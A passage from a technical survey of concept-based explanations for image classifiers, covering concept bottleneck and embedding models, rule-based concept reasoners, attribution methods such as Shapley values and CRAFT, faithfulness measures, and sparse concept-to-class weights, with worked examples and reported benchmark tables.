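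*Concepts from Representations* (2026) avoids the residual by rebuilding the features as a sparse sum of concept vectors and giving the final layer only the rebuilt version. If concept $j$ has coefficient $z_j$ and vector $v_j$, and class $k$ has weights $u_k$ on the features, the concept contributes $z_j\,(u_k\cdot v_j)$ to the class score. Any part of the features that the concepts can't rebuild is therefore unavailable to both the final layer and the user.

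### Concepts as vectors

A CEM keeps the final layer linear but replaces each score with a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors per concept from the backbone's features: $c_j^+$ for "present" and $c_j^-$ for "absent". A small scoring function reads both and outputs a probability $p_j$ that the concept is present. The model mixes the two vectors accordingly,

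$$c_j = p_j\,c_j^+ + (1-p_j)\,c_j^- ,$$

and passes all the mixtures to the final layer. The extra capacity is useful when the concept list is short. In a test on faces with only six concepts for 256 classes, the CEM was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

The explanation that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer for a prediction is the list of probabilities. An exact contribution also exists, since the final layer is linear. If $w_{kj}$ is now a list of weights, one for each entry of the vector, concept $j$ adds

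$$w_{kj}\cdot c_j = p_j\,(w_{kj}\cdot c_j^+) + (1-p_j)\,(w_{kj}\cdot c_j^-).$$

But both vectors depend on the photograph, so the probability doesn't determine the contribution. Two photographs might give:

| | $p_j$ for "red head" | $w_{kj}\cdot c_j^+$ | $w_{kj}\cdot c_j^-$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Second photograph | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.13 |

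The user sees a 90% chance of a red head both times. Displaying the contributions would reveal the difference, but nobody could tell what caused it because the entries of the vectors have no names. The bird's species is one likely cause. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of vectors for "white wings" and found that birds of the same type were close together, which they see as a sign of rich concept representations. This clustering also fits the 15-point bypass gap that Saralajew and colleagues measured in a CEM trained on per-photograph labels.

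### Weights that change with the input

A model can also keep one score per concept and let the weights vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, feed the input $x$ to two networks. One outputs concept scores $h_j(x)$ and the other outputs weights $\theta_j(x)$ for that particular input. The simplest version adds up the products:

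$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\,h_j(x).$$

The explanation is the list of pairs $(h_j, \theta_j)$, with a few training examples to illustrate each concept. For handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes and counted strongly in favour of "7".

The products add up exactly to the output, but this does little to guarantee an informative explanation. Let $F$ be any neural network, however opaque. If the first concept's score is always 1, the model can set $\theta_1(x) = F(x)$ and every other weight to zero. The products still add up to the output, but the explanation only attributes the whole output to concept 1.

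Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to behave like the coefficients of a linear model around each input. By the product rule,

$$\nabla f = \sum_j \theta_j \nabla h_j + \sum_j h_j \nabla \theta_j .$$

In a linear model the weights are constant and the second sum is zero. Training adds a penalty on the size of

$$\nabla f - \sum_j \theta_j\nabla h_j ,$$

which is exactly that second sum. Take a model with one concept, $h(x)=x$ and $\theta(x)=x$, so that $f(x)=x^2$. At $x=3$ the explanation shows a score of 3 and a weight of 3. The weight suggests that raising the score by 1 would add 3 to the output, but it adds 7. The slope at that point is 6, so the penalty is $|6-3| = 3$. A model with a constant weight of 3 gives the same output at $x=3$ and has no penalty.

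Training balances the penalty against accuracy, so the penalty makes the weights more stable but not constant. A user should read $\theta_j$ as a weight for inputs similar to the one being explained.

### A rule for each input

Some models replace the weighted sum with logic. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the deep concept reasoner, which builds a new rule for each input. Each concept has a CEM-style vector and a truth value between 0 and 1. For each class, one small network uses a concept's vector to determine whether the concept should appear as it is or negated, and another determines whether it is relevant. The model then applies the resulting rule to the truth values.

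For a picture of a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" left out as irrelevant. If "yellow" has a truth value of 0.9 and "round" 0.3, "not round" has a value of 0.7. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues tested, "and" takes the smallest value, so the output is 0.7. The explanation consists of the rule and the truth values, which also show that making the banana slightly yellower would not change the output, because "not round" has the smaller value.

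The explanation does not show why the model generated this rule. The networks that generate it take the vectors as input, and the vectors can hold much more information than the truth values. If "yellow" is true, the networks can produce a yes with the rule "yellow" and a no with the rule "not yellow". In principle, they could determine the class first and then generate a rule that gives that class.

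*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) limits this freedom with a fixed rulebook. Training produces a small set of rules, each marking every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each input, a neural selector picks one rule and the model checks it against the concept scores. The explanation is the chosen rule and its result. People can inspect the rulebook before the model is used, so it is also a kind of class-wide rule.

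The selector still reads the raw input, and Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for it to give any answer it likes:

- "Always yes" gives a yes.
- "All concepts present" gives a no whenever at least one concept is absent.
- "All concepts absent" gives a no whenever all of them are present.

With this rulebook the model can be as accurate as a network without concepts, but its explanations are worthless. Debot and colleagues discourage such solutions by training the rules to resemble the concept patterns of the positive examples they are applied to. A rule for apples should match the concepts of a typical apple. This makes the chosen rule more informative but doesn't explain why the model selects it.

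The rules may also be too weak to classify on their own. *CLMN* (2025), which builds similar rules for text, warns that a classifier using only its rules would perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the feature vectors.

### Sharing the credit for a combination

Logical rules raise a problem that sums don't have. Suppose that a species requires a red head and a striped wing, and that the model computes "A and B" as a product, $y = s_1s_2$, another standard choice in this kind of logic. The scores are 0.9 for the head and 0.5 for the wing, so $y = 0.45$. Several reasonable methods divide the credit differently:

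| Method | Red head (0.9) | Striped wing (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $\partial y/\partial s_j$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times score | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Removal (set the score to 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The gradient ranks the wing first because a small increase in its score would raise the output most. Removing either concept reduces the output to zero, so the removal method gives each the full 0.45 and counts their combination twice. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the concepts can be added. The first concept added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.45, so each gets half, and only the Shapley values sum to the output. With a linear final layer and a baseline of zero, the last three rows would have the same values.

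Every method in the table except the Shapley value does worse on "A or B", whose product form is $s_1+s_2-s_1s_2$. If both scores are 1, removing either concept leaves the value at 1, and both gradients are zero, whether or not they are multiplied by the scores. A user would conclude that neither concept mattered, whereas the Shapley value gives each concept 0.5.

These differences affect real models. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, use a graph network as the final layer so that concepts can influence one another. Each concept $v$ has a vector $h_v$, and its importance is the summed size of the gradient,

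$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial h_v}\right\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the probability of the predicted class. This number is never negative, so it can't show whether the concept counted for or against the class, and the importances don't add up to the prediction. It works better as a ranking of what the model is sensitive to than as a list of contributions.

### Dividing an ordinary network's logit

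For an ordinary network, the analyst has to choose the concepts as well as a way to credit them. The last layer is the easiest place to start because it is usually linear in the features. Interpretable basis decomposition rewrites the class's weight vector $u_k$ as a sum of concept directions and a remainder,

$$u_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj} v_j + r_k ,$$

which splits the logit in the same way:

$$u_k \cdot a = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\,(v_j\cdot a) + r_k\cdot a .$$

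Each term in the sum is a concept contribution, and the last term is again a residual. The network is unchanged, so the explanation applies to the model people use.

A difficulty is that $v_j \cdot a$ may not measure the concept alone. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs two directions: an encoding direction $e_j$, along which the network writes the concept into the features, and a decoding direction $d_j$, which reads it back out. The concept's contribution at one position of the image is

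$$(u_k \cdot e_j)\,(d_j \cdot a_p).$$

Suppose a network represents "red head" along $e = (0.6, 0.8)$ and something unrelated along $(1, 0)$. A photograph with 2 units of the first and 3 of the second has features $(4.2, 1.6)$. Taking the dot product of these features with $e$ gives 3.8, which mixes the two. Using $d = (0, 1.25)$ instead excludes the unrelated part and gives the correct amount, 2. With class weights of $(1, 0.25)$, each unit of "red head" adds 0.8 to the logit, so the concept contributes $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ of the total 4.6. Measuring the concept with $e$ instead of $d$ would give a contribution of 3.04.

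### Concepts found by factorisation

Other methods, such as ConceptSHAP and CRAFT, discover concepts by breaking the network's features into parts. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested these two and five other methods in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

ConceptSHAP searches for concept directions that preserve the network's accuracy. Its completeness score is the ratio of the accuracy achievable from the concepts to the network's own, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. If the network reaches 90%, the concepts 70% and guessing 10%, completeness is $(70-10)/(90-10) = 0.75$. The Shapley value then divides this score among the concepts. Suppose there are two concepts, and A alone has a completeness of 0.50 and B alone 0.45. A adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.40, and B gets the remaining 0.35.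 These are shares of accuracy over a dataset, so to explain one photograph, an analyst would have to divide its logit instead.

CRAFT approximates a matrix of features as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. One holds the concept directions and the other records how strongly each image region uses them. To measure importance, it multiplies the concept coefficients by random masks $m$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features and records the class's logit $y$. The total sensitivity index of concept $j$ is

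$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid m_{-j})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} ,$$

where $m_{-j}$ stands for all the other masks. In words, it is the share of the variation that remains when only concept $j$ still varies. For the "A and B" product with uniform masks, each concept's index is $4/7$, or 0.57. The two sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The scores of 0.9 and 0.5 cancel out of the formula, so the index shows neither the size of a contribution nor its sign.

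### Relevance and masking

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit backwards through the network as relevance. Each unit distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to it. If a unit has relevance 2 and its inputs added 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Concept relevance propagation restricts the backward pass to the channels that encode one concept, which gives a relevance score and a heat map for that concept.

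For a CBM's linear final layer, the basic rule gives each concept's weight times its score. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, used this rule to express contributions as percentages. For a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed, and the largest contribution, from white upperparts, was only 6.04%. In two of their four models, concepts that the model judged absent often received positive relevance, and concepts it judged present often received negative relevance. The researchers couldn't explain this pattern, but it depended on how they had trained the model, so it can't simply reflect how birds look.

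Masking removes part of the network's activity and measures the effect, without using backward rules. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a branch to an existing classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP's image embeddings. The concept score is the similarity between the branch's output and a phrase such as "red head". Gradients of that score are used to find the classifier channels that matter most for the concept. The method replaces those channels one after another with the layer's average value and plots the fall in the class's probability. The area under this curve is the concept's contribution, which can be negative.

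If the probability starts at 0.90 and masking three channels lowers it to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, the average drop is about 0.27. This calculation works at any depth, unlike methods that use only the last layer. But one channel can contribute to several concepts. If "red head" and "reddish bark" depend on the same channels in the same order, they receive identical contributions, even if the classifier uses only one of them.

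Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, measure how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in a later one. They compared ways of computing these contributions by inserting and deleting concepts, and Integrated Gradients did best. For the "A and B" product, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from zero and gives each concept 0.225, the same as the Shapley value.

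### How far explanations depart from the network

Because these methods simplify the network, someone has to check how much they lose. Kumar and Ahuja do this by trying to reconstruct the network's outputs from the explanation alone. They add up each concept's score times its stated importance,

$$\hat y_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, s_{kj},$$

and compare the result with the true logit for every class. They choose a plain sum because it resembles what a reader does with a chart of concepts. If a second neural network has to turn the explanation into a prediction, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts led there.

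Their main measure is the amount of misplaced probability,

$$\tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - \hat p_k| ,$$

averaged over images. If the network gives three classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the explanation implies 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is 0.20.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measures. A sound measure should distinguish a perfect explanation, which uses the weights of the network's own final layer, from a useless one made of random numbers. The measure published with ICE, another factorisation method, still gave a perfect score after they randomised the importances, because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million weights to rebuild the features. One version agreed with the classifier on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for a completely random one. With Kumar and Ahuja's measure, the misplaced probability was 0 for the perfect explanation,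 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with everything random.

They then applied it to seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs into the categories of Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects and animals:

| Method | Same top class as the network | Rank correlation across classes | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.932 |
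| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.195 |

Four methods pick the network's top class at least 98% of the time but still misplace between 20% and 60% of the probability. Agreement on the top class is therefore weak evidence, especially since even the explanation with random importances reached 97.5%.

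One reason for the errors is that most of these methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit images of other classes badly. Another reason is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the logits only with the help of residuals that the user never sees. Adding more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept with several directions, and their gains soon levelled off.

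The test is somewhat unfair to methods whose importances were not meant as weights in a sum, such as CRAFT, whose sensitivity indices have no sign and no natural scale. But a common error of scale can't explain all of the mismatch, because it doesn't affect the rank correlation, which is still low. The results more fairly suggest that a user can't recover the network's outputs by adding up the bars in these charts. The measure also covers only the final layer, so it doesn't assess methods such as CE-FAM that work deeper in the network.

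Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as an alternative. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. It can also produce features unlike those of any real image, and the network's response to such features means little.

### Attempts to close the gap

Some newer methods build the network's behaviour into the search for concepts. FACE factorises features as CRAFT does, but adds a penalty when the rebuilt features lead to different class probabilities. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called language-anchored decomposition (LAD). A language model suggests 25 concepts for a class, so each concept has a name from the start, and CLIP estimates how strongly each region of an image shows them. LAD holds these estimates fixed and, without changing the classifier, learns one direction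 per concept to rebuild the classifier's features as closely as possible.

Akash and colleagues compared four methods on 500 ImageNet classes. Insertion measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, and deletion how much it suffers without them. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Same top class as the network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
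| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD and FACE clearly outperform the older methods on deletion. The fixed estimates from CLIP seem to matter, since LAD kept its accuracy when it learned them freely, but its deletion score fell sharply. However, Kumar and Ahuja found these kinds of test inadequate. A method could do well on all three and still misstate the network's outputs for the other classes.

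LAD's chart for a single image has a more basic weakness. The percentage next to each concept is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat S_j\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \hat S_i\rVert\,\lVert W_i\rVert},$$

where $\hat S_j$ records how strongly the concept appears at each position and $W_j$ is its direction. The formula contains no class weights, so it gives the concept's share of the rebuilt features. If "green eyes" and "pointy ears" have products of 6 and 2, the chart shows 75% and 25%. If the classifier's weights for "cat" are at right angles to the direction for "green eyes", that concept adds nothing to the logit. Multiplying each concept's average strength by $u_k \cdot W_j$ would give its actual contribution to the rebuilt logit, and the classifier already contains the weights needed to compute it.

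## Concept-to-class weights as a summary of the model's rules

A list of contributions explains only one prediction. The concept-to-class weights of a linear final layer are the same for every input, so they give a rule for each class that a person can read before the model has classified anything. With standardised scores, $w_{kj}$ is the amount by which the logit of class $k$ rises when the score of concept $j$ rises by one standard deviation and the other scores stay the same. If the weight is 0.8, that rise multiplies the odds of class $k$, relative to any class with a weight of zero for concept $j$, by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2.

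### Flow diagrams and tables

Oikarinen and colleagues show the rules for two similar classes in a Sankey diagram, with concepts on the left and classes on the right. A line joins each concept to the classes that use it. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and "NOT" marks negative weights.

The main example compares the ImageNet classes "orange" and "lemon". "Citrus fruit" has strong connections to both. Orange colours lead to "orange", while yellow colours and limes lead to "lemon". Suppose that "citrus fruit" has a weight of 0.7 for both classes, and "an orange colour" has a weight of 0.6 for "orange" and 0 for "lemon". If a photograph is one standard deviation above average on both concepts, they add 1.3 to the score for "orange" and 0.7 to the score for "lemon". "Citrus fruit" separates the two fruits from the other 998 classes, and "an orange colour" distinguishes oranges from lemons.

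A diagram can also reveal a rule that would be hard to guess from a few predictions. In a model that recognises scenes, "a high elevation" leads to both "mountain" and "snowy mountain", and concepts for snow and ice lead to "snowy mountain". The concepts specific to plain "mountain" include "lava" and "crater", which might not appear in a chart for one photograph of a green hillside.

To keep the diagrams readable, Oikarinen and colleagues leave out weights between −0.05 and 0.05. The largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1, so a single omitted weight rarely matters much, but several together can. For example, twenty omitted weights of 0.04, each multiplied by a score of 1, add 0.8 to the logit. De Santis and colleagues use a higher cut-off of 0.1 in their M-CBM diagrams. The model still uses the omitted weights, so a caption should give their number and total size.

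When a model has only a few concepts and classes, a table can show all the weights. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a CBM to grade pain in sheep from eight states of the ears, eyes and nose. These are its weights for the ears and eyes:

| State | No pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ear flat | 0.107 | 0.135 | −0.113 |
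| ear rotated | 0.002 | 0.568 | 0.022 |
| ear flipped | −0.109 | −0.702 | 0.091 |
| eye open | 0.248 | −0.190 | −0.022 |
| eye partly closed | −0.248 | 0.190 | 0.022 |

In each column, the ear state with the largest weight is the one that the clinical pain scale assigns to that level. The concept labels contained no ranking of the states, so the model learned this order from the pain labels. The evidence for severe pain is weak because the weights are close to zero and there are only 24 images. The nose weights don't follow the scale at all.

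These weights need one adjustment before they can be interpreted. In a photograph with one visible ear, the scores for the three ear states sum to 1, so adding 5 to all three ear weights for a class would add 5 to its logit. Lowering the class's constant term by 5 would cancel the change, so the sign of a raw weight has no meaning. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán subtract the average weight within each part of the face, which leaves only the differences between weights. If an ear's score moves entirely from "rotated" to "flipped", the logit for moderate pain falls by 1.27 and the logit for severe pain rises by 0.07.

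### How training makes the rules short

A table like this would be useless for ImageNet, where the label-free CBM has 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, or about 4.5 million weights. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore train the final layer to set most weights to zero. They freeze the concept scores and minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(Ws_i + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{k,j} w_{kj}^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{k,j} |w_{kj}|\Big],$$

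where $s_i$ holds the standardised concept scores of photograph $i$, $y_i$ is its correct class, and $W$ contains all the weights. The term in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty.

The first term, $L$, is the classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to this loss, and $\alpha$ divides the penalty between the squares and the absolute values of the weights. Oikarinen and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.99$, which puts nearly all of the penalty on the absolute values.

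The absolute values are what produce exact zeros. Suppose that, without a penalty, the best value of some weight would be $a$, and that the loss near it is roughly $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. With the penalty, the best value becomes

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\frac{\max\big(0,\;|a| - \lambda\alpha\big)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.40, and a weight of 0.08 becomes exactly 0. A penalty on squares alone ($\alpha = 0$) would shrink them to 0.45 and 0.07 without removing either.

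The penalty on squared weights helps when two concepts are near-duplicates. If "red head" and "red crown" always have the same score, weights of 0.8 and 0 give the same logits as 0.4 and 0.4. The absolute values add up to 0.8 either way, but the squares add up to 0.64 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so the penalty slightly favours sharing the weight between the two concepts.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, which is another reason to standardise them. In the earlier "red head" example, a raw weight of 80 had the same effect as a standardised weight of 0.8, so the absolute-value penalty on this concept would be a hundred times larger without standardisation.

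Oikarinen and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights, less than 1% of the total, with an average of about 35 per class and just under eight per concept.

The table compares the accuracy of these sparse layers with that of dense layers, trained without the sparsity constraint:

| Dataset | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
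| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.7% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 72.0% | 74.1% |

Sparsity lowers accuracy by up to five points, but the dense model is practically unreadable. For a picture of a toy poodle, the dense model's ten largest contributions included "a ram", "pepper" and "a marshmallow". Almost all of the logit came from 4,512 other concepts.

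### Comparing models at equal sparsity

With random concept directions, as described earlier, accuracy rises with the number of concepts even though they mean nothing. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculate how many are needed. Let the backbone have $d$ features, and let $u$ be the weights that an ordinary linear classifier gives them for one class. If a dense final layer reads $m$ random concept scores, the expected squared error of its best approximation to that classifier's logit is at most

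$$V\Big(1 - \frac{m}{d}\Big)\lVert u\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } m < d,$$

where $V$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The error is zero once $m \ge d$. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 allow the final layer to reproduce the logit exactly.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models that have rules of the same length. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

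$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\#\{j : w_{kj}\neq 0\},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. In the earlier two-species example, A has three nonzero weights and B has two, so the NEC is 2.5. To reach a target, they start with a $\lambda$ so large that almost every weight is zero, lower it in steps until the NEC is close to the target, and then delete the smallest weights to match it exactly.

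Even models designed to be sparse differ in NEC. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports values from about 25 to 34 for five kinds of sparse model on five datasets, using one backbone. On CIFAR-100, a label-free CBM has an NEC of 24.8 and a post-hoc CBM 31.2, so comparing only their accuracy would favour the post-hoc model.

Srivastava and colleagues propose an NEC of 5, because a person can easily check five concepts. They also report the average accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30. Their own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to find the concepts in the training images, and its concept units learn from the resulting labels. The table compares it with a label-free CBM and a layer of random concepts:

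| Concept layer | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

With the shorter rules, random concepts fall about 19 points behind the label-free CBM on ImageNet but beat it by 15 points on birds. This is probably because the backbone used for birds had already learned to recognise these species, so even random mixtures of its features separate them well. With a general-purpose CLIP backbone, random concepts reach only 25.4% on birds at an NEC of 5, compared with 31.4% for the label-free CBM and 60.4% for VLG-CBM. A low NEC therefore limits how well meaningless concepts can perform, but the size of this effect depends on the backbone.

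Training a rule with five concepts is better than training a longer rule and showing only its largest weights, because the omitted weights can affect many predictions. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the birds by keeping the five largest weights for each species and deleting the rest. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions, and 81% and 98% of the predictions of two other CBMs. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it had been trained with an NEC of 5, so there was little left to delete.

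### Short rules built on random words

Another explanation for VLG-CBM's high accuracy is that its concept units can learn to recognise the class instead of the concept. The object detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which a language model suggested it. If "a long thin bill" is listed for one hummingbird species and no other bird, the label is "absent" for every other bird, whatever its bill looks like. The unit can then learn to predict the label by recognising the species.

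De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy on birds, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector searched for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and longer rules became more accurate again. So a model can be highly accurate with very short rules even if the words in them are irrelevant.

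M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when about three to five concepts explained each prediction. With ten or more, the two versions had similar accuracy. M-CBM's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only when the explanations are short.

### Counting weights or counting contributions

For these comparisons, De Santis and colleagues measured sparsity by the NCC, the average number of contributions, counted from the largest in absolute value, needed to reach 95% of the absolute total. With a 100% threshold, every nonzero contribution would count, and the NCC would equal the NEC because standardised scores are almost never exactly zero.

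The NEC measures the length of a class's whole rule, while the NCC measures how much of that rule a typical explanation needs. At 95%, the difference matters for varied classes. ImageNet's pineapple class, for instance, includes whole fruit in fields and peeled fruit. Suppose the class has six weights of 1.0, three for field concepts and three for peeled-fruit concepts, and a field photograph scores 3 on each field concept and −0.1 on each peeled-fruit concept. The absolute contributions total 9.3, and the field concepts supply 9.0 of that, or 97%. The class therefore counts as 6 in the NEC's average, but this photograph counts as only 3 in the NCC's.

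A limit on the NEC also restricts how many concepts a model with few classes can use. De Santis and colleagues' model for skin lesions has seven classes, so an NEC of 5 allows only 35 nonzero weights in total. The model used 29 concepts under that limit and reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 47 concepts and 72.8% with an NCC of 5. The difference in accuracy was about one point on birds and on ImageNet.

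They also compared models at several NCC levels. The averages cover six levels from 5 to 30:

| Model | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | Skin lesions, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP backbone | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
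| VLG-CBM, all concepts sought in all images | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Original network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

The models' averages on birds lie within about eight points of each other, but at an NCC of 5 the spread is more than 25 points. Published accuracies for longer rules therefore hide most of the difference between these models. (The ImageNet entries for VLG-CBM are missing because labelling every image for every concept would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.)

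*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the range to 100 effective concepts. It reports results for a label-free CBM on two datasets. As the number of effective concepts rose from 5 to 20, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 63.9% on one dataset and from 40.0% to 58.8% on the other. At 100 concepts, it was about 67% on both. Most of the gain came within the first 20 concepts, and a patient reader could still check a rule of that length.

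### Averages over a class

Weights describe how the model would use a concept, but not how often the concept appears in a class. To find that out, an analyst can average the concept scores over the class's images.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, study a model that can classify images into classes given only their names. To summarize a class, they average the concept scores of nine randomly chosen images and show the concepts with the highest averages. For the cardinal, these include "a red crest on the head" and "a red head", but also "heavy build", "a hard, red exterior" and "a pack of dholes". The bird model's concept list also contained the concepts written for ImageNet, and dholes are reddish wild dogs, so redness may explain the match. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that noise in CLIP and limits of the concept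 list cause such unexpected matches.

Nine images are also a small sample. If a concept's score has a standard deviation of 1 within the class, its average over nine images has a standard error of about 0.33. A more fundamental problem is that the profile omits the class name's concept scores. Each logit in this model is a sum of products of those scores and the image's concept scores.

Average contributions include both parts. With a linear final layer, a concept's average contribution is its weight times its average score, and these averages plus the constant add up to the average logit. The earlier example model gives species A the weights below. Suppose that the average standardised scores over A's photographs are as shown:

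| Concept | Weight for A | Average score | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow bill | **1.0** | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| striped back | −0.6 | **−1.8** | 1.08 |
| red head | 0.8 | 1.5 | **1.20** |

Bold marks the largest number in each column, ignoring signs. "Yellow bill" has the largest weight, so a given rise in its score would raise the logit most. The back differs most from the average bird's because this species has very few stripes there. The red head contributes the most support for the class on photographs of this species. A display of only the highest average scores would leave out the striped back, even though its absence contributes almost as much as the red head.

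Schrodi and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of an electric ray that their model misclassified as a stingray. Of the five concepts that contributed most to "electric ray", "dotted ray skin" had the largest weight (0.48). "Blue/green dots" had by far the highest score (5.87) but a weight of only 0.10. The largest contribution (0.89) came from "blue dotted ray skin", which had neither the largest weight nor the highest score.

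Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in an average. If a concept has a weight of 0.9 and scores 2 on males and −2 on females, and there are equally many of each, its average contribution is zero even though it moves every logit by 1.8. Averaging the absolute contributions gives 1.8, which measures how much the concept matters regardless of direction.

### Logical rules and trees

The weights alone don't determine which combinations of concepts are enough for a class, because that also depends on the constant. Suppose that "red head" ($h$) and "striped wing" ($t$) are each 0 or 1, and that the model predicts a species when its logit is positive. The logit $2h + 2t - 3$ is positive only if both concepts are present, while $2h + 2t - 1$ is positive if at least one is. A flow diagram would look the same for both, but the logical rules "red head and striped wing" and "red head or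 striped wing" show the difference.

Some rules can't be written as concept-to-class weights. For example, in a hypothetical species, males have a red head and plain wings, and females have a plain head and striped wings, while birds with both features or neither belong to other species. Let $h$ and $t$ be 1 when a bird has a red head and striped wings, respectively, and 0 otherwise. For a linear logit $w_1h + w_2t + b$, rejecting birds with neither feature requires $b < 0$, and accepting males and females requires $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding the last two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b > 0$, so the model wrongly accepts birds with both features. A decision tree can represent the rule by splitting on the head, then on the wings, and accepting birds with exactly one of the two features.

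Oikarinen and colleagues mention neural-backed decision trees as an alternative to a linear final layer. Debot and colleagues train a rulebook that gives each class a fixed set of logical rules, although the network still selects which rule to apply. Such rules are easy to read only when they are short, since a tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 leaves.

### TCAV scores for ordinary networks

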